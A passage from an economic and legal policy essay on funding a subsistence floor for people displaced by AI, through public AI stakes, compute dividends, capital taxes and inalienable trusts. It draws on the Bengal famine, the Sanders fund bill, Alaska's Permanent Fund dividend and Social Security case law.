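One of Ó Gráda's own results favors Sen. Crop losses were proportionately largest in western Bengal, but most deaths were in the east, where black-market prices rose much higher. In a comparison of 24 districts, the fall in farm output did not help explain where deaths rose most. Ó Gráda takes this as some support for the entitlement approach, since rice did not move from places with more of it to places with less.

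The argument continues in *Ethical and Economic Problems with Elahi’s Paper ‘FAD’* (Bowbrick, 2026), which rejects the suggestion that the dispute is mostly about words. Bowbrick's criticism is limited to Bengal, whereas *Ingredients of Famine Analysis* (Sen, 1981) makes the general claim that famines often happen without any significant fall in food per head. The Bengal evidence most likely shows that food was somewhat short and that war, prices and policy determined who went without.

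### Famine and abundance

The remedy depends heavily on whether food was short. In 1800 Malthus described a parish that gives the poor enough money to buy their usual bread after a bad harvest. The price of bread rises until the allowance no longer covers it, so the parish raises the allowance and the price rises again. In Sen's small model of this process, if there is less food than everyone needs and the payments keep rising to match its price, the process ends only when rich and poor have equal incomes and, in Malthus's words, "all the people would starve together."

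In the village, payments could save everyone because there were 120 units of food for 100 people. With 90 units, no payment could have saved everyone. If Sen is right about Bengal, giving laborers money could have prevented most of the starvation, but if Ó Gráda is right, grain also had to be shipped in. Ó Gráda notes that the food minister could not apply the official famine relief rules because there was not enough food for the rations they prescribed.

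An economy with AGI would be much more like the village than like Bengal. It could produce far more than people need to live, so Malthus's objection would not apply unless machines took so much land or energy that food became scarce. Bengal is therefore a poor guide to whether such an economy could provide a floor, but it is more useful as evidence about markets and property. Food in the shops did not help people who could not pay, and the police protected the shops. A day's work lost three quarters of its value in rice in just 17 months. The government did not adopt relief for destitute people in Calcutta as official policy until August 1943, three months after wages had reached their lowest point against rice.

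The laborers' wages also recovered after a good harvest, and by December 1943 they could buy 79% as much rice as two years earlier. Famine relief can be planned to end when people can again earn enough to eat, but guaranteed subsistence for people replaced by machines would have to last indefinitely, which no famine has tested.

Sen's remarks on rich countries are closer to the case of AGI. He wrote in 1981 that social security, rather than average wealth, kept Britain and America free of famine. Large numbers of people were out of work for long periods, and many of them would have starved without it. Their labor earned nothing, and they ate because the law entitled them to an income. But most of them could expect to work again, and many of the people who paid for their benefits could imagine needing the same help.

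## Would a public stake in AI, or a share of computing power, cover the cost of living?

If wages fail, people could live on income from capital, but most people own very little. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, reports that the richest tenth own 93% of all equities.

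Poorer people mostly own the wrong kind of capital to benefit from AI. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorest 50% of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. The companies that stand to gain most from AI often stay private, so ordinary savers can't buy shares in them. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

### How large a stake is enough

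The stake a person needs is their yearly subsistence divided by the payout rate:

*S* = *R*/*p*,

where *p* is the fraction of the stake they can spend each year, after inflation, without shrinking it. Other income lowers the requirement, so for now Marta needs only enough to cover her $3,000 gap.

| Payout rate | To cover Marta's $3,000 gap | To cover her whole $10,000 | To reach the US poverty guideline, $15,960 |
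|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $100,000 | $333,300 | $532,000 |
| 4% | $75,000 | $250,000 | $399,000 |
| 5% | $60,000 | $200,000 | $319,200 |
| 10% | $30,000 | $100,000 | $159,600 |

Full automation might make a much smaller stake sufficient. If capital returned 40% a year, as it does at the end of Korinek and Suh's simulation, Marta could live on the return from $25,000 worth of machines, provided she owned them by then.

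Norway already has a large enough fund. Its oil fund is worth more than $2 trillion, according to *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. That is roughly $350,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people, and paying out 3% a year would give each person a little over $10,000 annually. The United States has about 60 times as many people, so it would need a fund about 60 times as large to pay the same amount per person.

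### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate in June 2026. It would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Each company would issue new shares to a federal fund until the fund held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares worth $100 each would issue another 100 million. The business would be worth no more than before, so each share would be worth about $50. The fund, rather than any individual, would own the new shares, and seven commissioners would vote them.

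In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's Senate office estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,023 for each of about 342 million people. That is $2.80 a day, slightly less than the World Bank's extreme poverty line and 6% of the federal poverty guideline for someone living alone.

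| Yearly payment to everyone | Total per year | Fund needed at 5% | Compared with $7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,023, Sanders's estimate | $0.35 trillion | $7 trillion | 1× |
| $3,000, Marta's present gap | $1.0 trillion | $21 trillion | 3× |
| $8,250, a quarter of the guideline for a family of four | $2.8 trillion | $56 trillion | 8× |
| $10,000, Marta's whole need | $3.4 trillion | $68 trillion | 10× |
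| $15,960, the guideline for one person | $5.5 trillion | $109 trillion | 16× |

An income floor doesn't have to pay everyone. If only the 42% of Americans without shares received $10,000 each, the fund would need about $29 trillion. Share ownership is a crude test, because many shareholders own very little and some people without shares are well off, but the figure suggests that a fund four times the size of Sanders's could meet a good part of the need. If AI companies gained 20% a year in value after paying dividends, his fund would reach $29 trillion in about eight years and $109 trillion in about fifteen. Wages might fall before then. US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the British magazine Prospect, so at its starting size Sanders's fund would replace about 3% of their pay.

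### Where the cash would come from

The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares, so the money would have to come mainly from dividends. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for it to receive $350 billion. Some chipmakers and cloud companies earn large profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not, as Munis (2026) notes in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*. When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if that continued, he answered, "We will see what happens," and added that the public could not lose money on shares it had received for free. The Treasury would indeed lose nothing, but people who had come to rely on the payment would lose income if dividends fell.

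Nobody would have a right to the $1,000, either. The bill authorizes Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's average market value each year, and Congress would decide how to divide that sum among checks, health care, education, housing and the environment. If Congress appropriated nothing, there would be no payments, even if the companies were doing well.

A fall in share prices would also cut the payout, a risk Fortune (2026) raises. If AI shares lost half their value, the $1,023 payout would shrink to about $510. The bill averages the fund's value over a single year, which smooths out a bad month but not a long slump. But a stake in AI works partly as insurance, because AI companies should earn most in the futures where people have lost the most work. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) report this argument in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a survey of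 proposals, and it is a good reason to prefer AI shares to assets such as government bonds.

The insurance could fail, however, if the payout follows the market price. Trammell and Patel note that share prices may fall while dividends rise. Suppose a share pays $5 a year forever and the interest rate is 5%, so the share is worth $100. Automation then raises the dividend to $20 and the interest rate to 40%, so the share is worth only $50. A rule that pays out 5% of market value would now give people $2.50 per share instead of $5, even though the dividend had quadrupled. A rule that passed on the dividends would avoid this problem, but it would pay nothing in years when the companies paid none.

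### What it would do to investment

Sanders's office describes the tax as one-time, but the bill also requires a company to give the fund a free share for every share it issues later, including those it gives employees. Otherwise the fund's 50% stake would shrink whenever a company issued new shares.

Suppose a fund owns half of a company worth $10 billion, and the company sells $1 billion of new shares to build a data center. The fund gets another $1 billion of shares for free. If the data center is worth what it cost, the company is now worth $11 billion. The fund owns $5.5 billion of that, the new investors own $1 billion, and the earlier private owners have $4.5 billion, half a billion less than before. The earlier owners break even only if the data center adds $2 billion to the company's value.

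A company could avoid this by borrowing or by reinvesting its profits. A young company can do neither if it has no profits and banks consider it too risky, so the burden would fall hardest on new competitors. An annual tax on profits would do less damage to them and would raise nothing from them until they made money.

### A government that owns what it regulates

In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government can't be neutral toward companies it partly owns. It also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and may have to sue them, he says. The same conflict comes up over a much smaller stake in Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026). Schneier, in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, expects public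 ownership to lead to looser regulation. He argues that if the value of the fund's Nvidia shares doubles when the chipmaker grows from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's managers will promote chip sales as zealously as any private investor.

Sanders has tried to prevent this. His bill would require commissioners to promote worker welfare, public safety and fair competition, and the directors they appoint could put those goals ahead of a company's profits. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy group, argues that if directors with identical goals sit on the boards of rival companies, they may coordinate those companies' actions, even though the bill forbids it.

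The conflict would get worse if the fund grew large enough to cover basic living costs. Today a commissioner who voted to delay a dangerous model might cost each American a few dollars of a $1,000 bonus. If the same shares paid for most people's food, the delay would cut their food budgets, and many would probably want the model released. That is a reason to spread the assets of a subsistence fund across the economy rather than concentrate them in the companies that most need restraint.

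### OpenAI's fund and Trump's partnership

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, which would spread the risk better than Sanders's fund. OpenAI says returns "could" go directly to citizens. Gardels notes that OpenAI does not say how to seed the fund. OpenAI also gives no size or payout rate, so nobody can calculate whether the payments would cover subsistence. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and by June it had received more than 400 responses.

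In *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, OpenAI also suggests automatic support, such as cash, training and wage insurance, that expands once disruption from AI passes a defined threshold. This might matter more to Marta than the fund, because it would respond to lost wages rather than company profits.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier suggested taxing companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund kept all the shares, it would own about 1 − 0.975<sup>*t*</sup> of each company after *t* years, or 5% after two years and half after 27. Altman met Sanders in June and told him the public should have equity in AI companies, but he couldn't support a 50% stake.

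A month later, The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) that OpenAI was in early talks about a public ownership deal. A 5% stake would be worth $50 billion for every $1 trillion of OpenAI's value, and an annual payout of 5% of that stake would give each American about $7. This is negligible as an income floor unless many other companies make the same offer and grow enormously.

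President Trump told reporters in June that the public could become partners in the AI revolution, which he said "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). According to Munis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favors a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the equity into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Those accounts would not help an adult who loses her wage. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has suggested "universal capital accounts".

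None of these plans had become law by early December 2026. According to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), the Congressional Research Service found that the administration had released no details of its talks with AI companies as of July. It also warned that companies or shareholders might challenge Sanders's compulsory transfer as unconstitutional. Government stakes were still under debate in November, when Kyrylenko's *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (2026) made a right-wing case against them, arguing that they would concentrate power in Washington.

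Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced his bill, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both houses, but a new version would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The idea seems popular, as the Hoover Institution cites recent polling in which most American workers support some kind of AI investment fund or dividend. That support doesn't mean they agree on who should pay for it.

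### A share of computing power

In a 2024 podcast interview, Altman wondered whether "universal basic compute" might make more sense than a universal basic income. Each person would get a share of the computing power behind a future AI model and could use it, sell it or donate it. This is one form of *compute dividend*, which regularly gives each person computing capacity or the income from it. OpenAI's newer "Right to AI" promises only affordable access and training, which a person could not sell.

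If Marta received computing power, she might use some of it for medical or legal advice, but she would have to sell most of it to pay for food and rent, so its price matters. If compute gets 30% cheaper every year, a fixed quantity that sells for $1,000 today will sell for about $170 in five years. A fixed share of all income from compute could still grow, because the total quantity is growing. If the quantity doubles each year while the price falls 30%, total income grows 40% a year.

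| Year | Fixed quantity of compute | Fixed share of income, if total compute doubles each year | Fixed share of income, if total compute grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $700 | $1,400 | $840 |
| 3 | $343 | $2,744 | $593 |
| 5 | $168 | $5,378 | $418 |

The share of income holds its value only if the quantity of computing power grows at least 43% a year, enough to offset the fall in price. A fixed quantity loses value as the price falls. If a whole server earns $60,000 a year, Marta can live on the income from a sixth of one. After five years of falling prices, she would need almost a whole server.

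A person who has to sell an allotment of one company's compute to pay this month's rent will take whatever price is on offer, and if the company is the main buyer, it can offer very little. Paying people a share of the income in cash would avoid this problem.

Growiec and colleagues give a reason to want a claim on hardware rather than on AI software. In their model, output is

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*)),

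where *K* is physical capital, including chips and robots, *H* is human thinking and *AI* is AI software. Production needs both hardware and instructions. Once AI can supply all the instructions, software is easy to copy and hardware is what stays scarce, so the share of income that goes to hardware rises toward 100% and software's share falls toward zero. A tax on AI output, such as a charge per token of text, would then raise less and less relative to the economy. Owning a company that only develops models might also turn out badly. Sanders's fund would hold chipmakers, data centers and robot makers as well, which looks like the better bet if the model is right.

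Growiec and colleagues also discuss a plan to cap the number of chips and robots. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project, Larsen and colleagues propose that governments auction permits to build them and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". The cap would protect the dividend by keeping compute from becoming as cheap as it otherwise might. Permits are also harder to evade than a tax, because a company must buy them before it builds. If permits lasted forever, the revenue would stop once the cap was reached, but governments could keep collecting it by renting permits out by the year.

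### How much would AI have to earn?

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, works out how productive AI must become before a government could use the income from it to pay every American adult $12,000 a year. That would cost 11% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. In his model, the payment is affordable once

*γ* ≥ [(*B*/*Y*) / (*Θ*(1 − *c*) *α*<sup>1−*ρ*</sup> *A*<sup>*ρ*</sup> *κ*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)]<sup>*σ*</sup>.

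Here *γ* is the productivity of AI on the tasks that machines do, relative to automation before AI, and *B*/*Y* is the cost of the payments as a share of GDP. The government captures a fraction *Θ* of the income from automated capital after operating costs, which are a fraction *c* of that income. Machines can do a fraction *α* of tasks, *κ* is the ratio of capital to output, *A* is general technology, and *σ* measures how easily one task can replace another, with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

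Nayebi sets *c* at 60%, *α* at 42% and *Θ* at 14.5%, which is roughly the effective federal income tax rate for large US companies. With these values, AI must be about 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. If the government captured a third of the income instead, 3.2 times would be enough. He concludes that raising the public share from low to moderate can substitute for a great deal of technical progress.

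The figure of 5.6 can't be right, though. If costs take 60% of the income from automated capital and the government captures 14.5% of the rest, it gets 5.8% of the total. Even if automated capital earned all of GDP, that would be only about half of the 11% of GDP that the payments cost. The government must capture at least 27.5% of what remains after costs, however productive AI becomes. Of the national tax rates that Nayebi tries in his model, only Japan's, at just under 30%, is high enough. The rates for Singapore, Sweden, Norway and the United Arab Emirates are all too low.

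| Share of AI income the government captures | Share of GDP that automated capital must earn, if costs take 60% | If costs take 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 190% (impossible) | 108% (impossible) |
| 33% | 83% | 48% |
| 50% | 55% | 31% |
| 100% | 28% | 16% |

The formula behind the threshold is also odd because raising *γ* lowers total output when capital and labor stay the same, whereas better AI should not. Growiec and colleagues reach a nearly opposite result for an economy that still needs people for some essential tasks. In that economy, AI's share of income eventually shrinks as AI becomes more plentiful, so waiting for better AI doesn't solve the funding problem.

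Nayebi's main point, that public capture matters at least as much as capability, still holds, and the corrected arithmetic strengthens it. He also shows that payments would be easier to fund from a few dominant AI companies than from many competing ones, because the dominant companies would earn larger profits. He is careful not to recommend such concentration. Some of those profits would come from higher prices, which the people receiving the payments would also have to pay.

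### Taxing capital instead of owning it

A government could leave the shares with their present owners and tax the income. Growiec and colleagues find that this can give people the same income as public ownership, provided payments rise with total capital income. Owners would have a continuing reason to hide income, move it abroad, or lobby for the payments to grow more slowly. For subsistence, the payments need to keep up only with the price of food and housing, which is a weaker requirement than growing as fast as the economy.

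Trammell and Patel think that in a fully automated economy, a high, progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide, would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing without limit. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, scrutinizes that claim and the claim that the labor share will fall to zero. Guaranteeing subsistence requires much less than capping inequality, because owners could become a million times richer than Marta while she still had her $10,000.

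The tax would slow growth more than it does today, because growth would depend only on investment once labor no longer limited production. Suppose capital returns 20% a year and its owners reinvest all of it. If the government takes a quarter of the return and people spend it on food and rent, the economy grows 15% a year instead of 20%. After 20 years it is 16 times its original size rather than 38 times. That is a large loss, but an economy 16 times as big as today's can feed everyone, so slower growth is a weak argument against guaranteeing subsistence.

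Capital flight is a more serious problem. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are and puts all new investment in the other country. The low-tax country has twice as much capital after around a decade if the return is 5%, but after only a year if the return is 100%. Robot factories also don't need skilled local workers, so they can be built almost anywhere.

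According to a summary of Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company that moved its headquarters abroad would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. But new investors could still form a new company and build the next data center abroad. One proposal that Growiec and colleagues review would instead base each company's contribution on its sales within the country, so a company could avoid contributing only by giving up its customers there.

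Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, but a land tax alone would not raise enough. Natural resources now earn at most about 5% of income, so even a 100% tax on those earnings would raise no more than that. Since 11% of GDP would pay each American adult $12,000, 5% would pay about $5,500, a little over half of what Marta needs. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources' share of income to rise eventually, as machines fill the available land, but perhaps not for a long time.

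### People in countries without AI companies

Nearly all of these plans would pay the citizens of one rich country. The $350 billion from Sanders's fund, divided among eight billion people, would give each of them $44 a year. Paying only the 811 million people below the World Bank's extreme poverty line would cost far less than supporting everyone. Even if they had no income, giving each of them $1,095 a year would cost $888 billion, which a fund of about $18 trillion could pay at 5% a year. The obstacle is that the people who need the money can't vote in the countries that could tax the companies.

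The governments of poor countries would have little to tax. Growiec and colleagues point out that when foreigners own the machines, the income from them goes abroad. Poor countries have grown quickly in recent decades by putting new equipment in the hands of underused workers, and Trammell and Patel expect this growth to slow or stop once equipment no longer needs workers. Minerals and oil won't make up for the lost growth, partly because foreigners own much of those too, including about half of South Africa's natural resources.

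Money from the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, could reach people in any country. An AI company would promise to give away part of its profits for the benefit of humanity if they became extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. Making the promise costs a company little because such profits are unlikely, which may be why a company would agree. For the same reason, companies might pay nothing when people first need the money. If the threshold were 1% of world output, currently more than $1 trillion a year, fifty companies that each earned 0.9% would together take 45% of world output and owe nothing.

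## Can a stake be made impossible to sell, seize or repeal?

A fund that paid someone $10,000 a year would not protect them for long if they could sell their share to settle a hospital bill, or if the next legislature could spend the money on something else. Lawyers have been blocking such sales fairly effectively for well over a century, but it is harder to stop a government from cutting its own payments.

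### Property rules, liability rules and inalienability

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) classifies entitlements by how the law protects them. An entitlement is anything the state will defend a person's right to have or do. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a *liability rule*, someone can take or destroy it without the holder's consent, but must pay an amount that a court or another public body sets. The law can also make an entitlement inalienable by forbidding its sale in some or all circumstances.

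Suppose a property rule protects Marta's $75,000 stake. An investor can buy it only at a price she accepts, and she might accept $50,000 when she is ill. Under a liability rule, the government could take the stake against her will and pay her what an assessor thinks it is worth.

Most property falls under more than one of these rules. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a property rule protects a house against a private buyer, a liability rule protects it against a government that wants the land, and the owner can't validly sell it while drunk.

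A liability rule might protect Marta's subsistence well enough if the compensation were full, since she could buy another stake. But an annual payment that nobody may sell has no market price, so the assessor would have to guess its value. If the guess were half the true value, the compensation would cover only half of her subsistence.

### Trusts and Social Security checks

A *spendthrift trust* is the classic way to give someone an income they can't sell. For example, a mother who worries about her son's debts gives money to a trustee, who must pay the son $10,000 a year under terms that forbid him to transfer his right to the payments. If he signs away the next ten years of payments to a lender, the trustee still pays the son. His creditors generally can't seize the capital or future payments either, and must wait until he has been paid. American courts have mostly upheld such trusts since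 the late nineteenth century, though they usually make an exception for child support.

The United States gives tens of millions of people similar protection through Social Security, its public pension and disability program. Section 207 of the Social Security Act bars beneficiaries from transferring their right to future benefits and bars most creditors from seizing them. Benefits remain protected after they are deposited in a bank. Under a 2011 federal rule, a bank that receives a creditor's order must leave the account holder up to two months of directly deposited benefits. Courts can still take benefits for child support and alimony, and the federal government can take part of them for debts to itself.

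Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a public oil fund but protects that money only partly. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*, the state banned people from signing their dividends over to others by regulation in 1989 and by statute in 1992. *Assignments* (2014), a section of the Alaska Statutes, voids any such deal unless the recipient is a government agency or a court. Yet in 1998 the state raised the share of a dividend that a private creditor can take through a court judgment from 55% to 80%, and *Exemption of and levy on permanent fund dividends* (2024), another section of the statutes, still exempts only 20%. A hospital can therefore sue an Alaskan who owes it money and take $960 of this year's $1,200 dividend, even though the patient can't sell the dividend to the hospital.

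A ban on sale is therefore incomplete without a ban on seizure by creditors.

### Allotments, vouchers and Alaska Native shares

The Dawes Act of 1887 allowed the US government to divide Native American reservations, which tribes had mostly held in common, into individual farms called allotments. The head of a family typically received 160 acres. The government held the title in trust for 25 years, during which the owner couldn't sell or mortgage the land. After that, the land became ordinary private property.

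Native Americans owned about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the allotment policy. Individual owners lost about 27 million acres, less than a third of the total loss. Most of the rest, about 60 million acres, was never allotted to individuals, so a permanent ban on selling allotments would not have saved it. Once officials had handed out the farms, they treated much of the remaining reservation land as "surplus" and opened it to settlers.

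Many owners who lost their farms had not chosen to sell, either. From 1906 the Secretary of the Interior could end a trust early for anyone he judged competent, and officials did this for thousands of people who had not asked. The land then became taxable, and local governments seized farms whose owners couldn't pay the tax. Congress, which had created the ban on sale and then weakened it, restored it in 1934 by extending the remaining trusts indefinitely. For most of that period, many of the owners were not citizens and had no vote.

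The trusts that survived had another weakness, because owners who couldn't sell also couldn't leave a bad trustee. The government collected rent and oil royalties on the owners' behalf, but its records were too poor to account properly for the money. In 2009 it agreed to a $3.4 billion settlement of a lawsuit brought on behalf of hundreds of thousands of owners.

Russians were free to sell their privatization vouchers. In 1992 the government offered every citizen, including children, a voucher that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Each had a face value of 10,000 rubles. Prices rose about 26-fold that year, many people badly needed cash, and in the spring of 1993 a voucher sold for less than $10. Some people sold theirs on the street. Others put them into investment funds, some of which collapsed or disappeared with the vouchers.

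A ban on sale would have kept the vouchers with their first owners but probably would not have given those owners much to live on. Managers and workers could buy a majority of their own company's shares on favorable terms, and small outside shareholders had little power to make them pay dividends. In 1995 the government used a separate program, without vouchers, to hand stakes in several of the most valuable oil and metal companies to a few well-connected banks.

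The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 came much closer to creating an inalienable stake. Alaska Natives received about 44 million acres and $962.5 million in exchange for giving up their claims to the rest of Alaska. The land and most of the money went to new corporations, 12 (later 13) for regions and about 200 for villages. Almost 80,000 people enrolled, and each typically received 100 shares in a regional corporation. They could not sell the shares for 20 years.

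As the ban neared its end, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and get the land with them. Congress amended the law so that the ban continues until a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it, and none of the regional corporations appears to have done so. Shareholders can leave their shares to heirs or give them to close relatives, but they can't pledge them for a loan. Shareholders can therefore end the ban together, but one who needed to sell, for example to pay a hospital bill, would have to persuade a majority of the others.

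The shares have stayed with their owners but have not provided a dependable income. Several corporations came close to bankruptcy in the 1980s, and dividends have varied enormously among corporations. Anyone born after 1971 got nothing under the original law except by inheritance, although some corporations have since voted to issue shares to younger people.

These endowments differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ban. It does suggest that making a stake inalienable can keep it in its owner's hands for decades, and that whether it pays enough to live on depends on who manages it.

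### Should Marta be allowed to sell?

Marta may know better than any legislator whether selling her stake is worth it. If the hospital will not treat her without $40,000, a ban on sale could kill her. The ban would also stop her from borrowing against the stake to open a repair shop or move to a cheaper town, because lenders want collateral they can seize. Native American owners have had this problem for generations because banks are reluctant to lend against land that the government holds in trust.

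Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons why a society might still forbid a sale. One is paternalism, the belief that others can judge better than Marta what is good for her. They distinguish this from *self-paternalism*, in which people restrict their own later choices, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Marta might vote for a ban while she is healthy because she knows she would sell if she were frightened. That is a good reason to apply the ban to people who would have voted the same way, but a dying woman without children might reasonably prefer to sell and spend the money.

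The better argument, at least in a society that would not let Marta starve, is the cost to other people. If she sells her $75,000 stake for $50,000 and spends the money, her neighbors have to find $3,000 a year to replace the lost income. At a 4% return, that commitment is worth $75,000 if it lasts indefinitely, so the public would be paying $75,000 for her to have $50,000. It could instead let her sell and charge the buyer for this cost, but nobody would pay a $75,000 charge on top of the price. Calabresi and Melamed make the same point about selling land to a polluter, that banning sales is cheaper than imposing a charge high enough to stop them all.

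This argument supports a ban only for the part of the stake that covers subsistence. If Marta had $400,000 of shares and needed $250,000 to live on, she could sell or pledge the other $150,000 at no cost to anyone else.

Credit would not help much for someone whose income only just covers subsistence. If Marta gets $10,000 a year, needs all of it, and borrows $1,000 for an operation, she will have only $9,000 to live on in the year she repays it, even without interest. She needs insurance that pays for the operation. A government that makes her stake inalienable should therefore also cover the emergencies that would have made her want to sell it.

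### Alaska's protected fund and unprotected dividend

In 1976, shortly before large oil revenues began arriving, Alaska voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar revenue must go into it. The state can use the principal only for investments that produce income, and spending it would require another constitutional amendment (*Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, Alaska Supreme Court, 2017).

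Alaska's first plan for paying out some of the fund's income, passed in 1980, gave each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood. The US Supreme Court struck it down for treating newcomers unequally, and the state paid everyone an equal $1,000 in 1982 instead. Under the formula the statute then set, the fund's managers add up its net income over the past five fiscal years and take 21% of the total. The state splits half of that equally among eligible residents as dividends. If the fund earned $4 billion a year for five years, the total would be $20 billion, 21% of that would be $4.2 billion, and $2.1 billion would go to dividends. With 600,000 recipients, each would get $3,500.

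In 2016 the legislature approved a transfer of about $1.36 billion under the formula. Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut it to $696 million. The legislature could have overridden him with the votes of three quarters of its members, but did not. Each resident received $1,022, about half what they had expected. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker said the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends.

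State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, citing a sentence in the 1976 amendment that sends the fund's income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". They argued that the dividend statute was such a law, so the money should move automatically, without an annual vote or a possible veto. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed. Another clause of the constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue for a special purpose, and the court found that the 1976 amendment made an exception only for money going into the fund. It concluded that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs."

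The Alaska Department of Law took the ruling to mean that the legislature's own cut in 2017 was also constitutional. Wielechowski complained to the Juneau Empire, in *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*, that the governor and the legislature could now ignore a statute that requires the payments. They have done so several times since.

| Year | Paid to each resident | Full dividend | Share paid |
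|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1,022 | about $2,000 | about half |
| 2025 | $1,000 | about $3,900 | 26% |
| 2026 | $1,200 | about $3,650 | 33% |

The full amounts for 2025 and 2026 come from the governor's budget proposals. The 2025 dividend was the smallest in the state's history after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The latest payments began on October 1, 2026, and include $200 of energy relief, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Lawmakers set the amount in a bill, and nearly 600,000 people were due to receive it, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The governor had proposed $3,650 in the Office of the Alaska Governor's *FY 2027 Budget at a Glance*. That full dividend would have covered Marta's $3,000 gap, but the $1,200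 the legislature chose would leave her $1,800 short.

The legislature had a serious reason for the cut, since a full dividend for 600,000 people would have cost about $1.5 billion more than the state paid them. The governor's budget would have drawn close to that amount from the state's main reserve, a withdrawal that KTOO's *Dunleavy’s proposed budget requires $1.5B from savings* (2025) put at about half of Alaska's remaining savings. The people who wrote the state constitution disliked reserved revenue for this reason, because it prevents elected officials from moving money to whatever is most urgent.

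But an equal cut for everyone takes the largest share of income from the poor. Losing $2,450 takes almost a quarter of a $10,000 income and 1% of a $245,000 income. Keithley (2026), in *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, argues that cutting the dividend takes more from 80% of Alaska families than other ways of raising the money would. Keithley, who campaigns against the cuts, puts the full 2026 dividend even higher, at roughly $3,900.

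Alaska's dividend still has a better record than most public promises. The state has paid it every year since 1982, and someone who received every payment through 2024 got $52,831, or about $1,229 a year, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. The state constitution has protected the fund's principal, but lawmakers decide each year how much of its income people get. Sanders's proposed AI fund would give Congress the same choice. Alaska's voters could take away that choice by putting the dividend formula into the constitution, but the state would then have less money for schools or emergencies in a bad year.

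### Social Security is not property

Ephram Nestor came to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913 and qualified for an old-age pension in 1955. The following year the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939. Under a 1954 law, deportation on that ground also ended his pension. Nestor argued that he had earned the pension through his work and that Congress could not take it away.

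The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Nestor in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), by five votes to four. It held that workers have no "accrued property rights" in their future benefits. Unlike an annuity, which is a contract with payments based on the premiums paid, Social Security gives workers no contractual right, and their benefits depend on their earnings record rather than the taxes they paid. Congress had also reserved the right to alter or repeal any part of the Social Security Act, and the Court thought Congress needed that freedom to respond to changing conditions.

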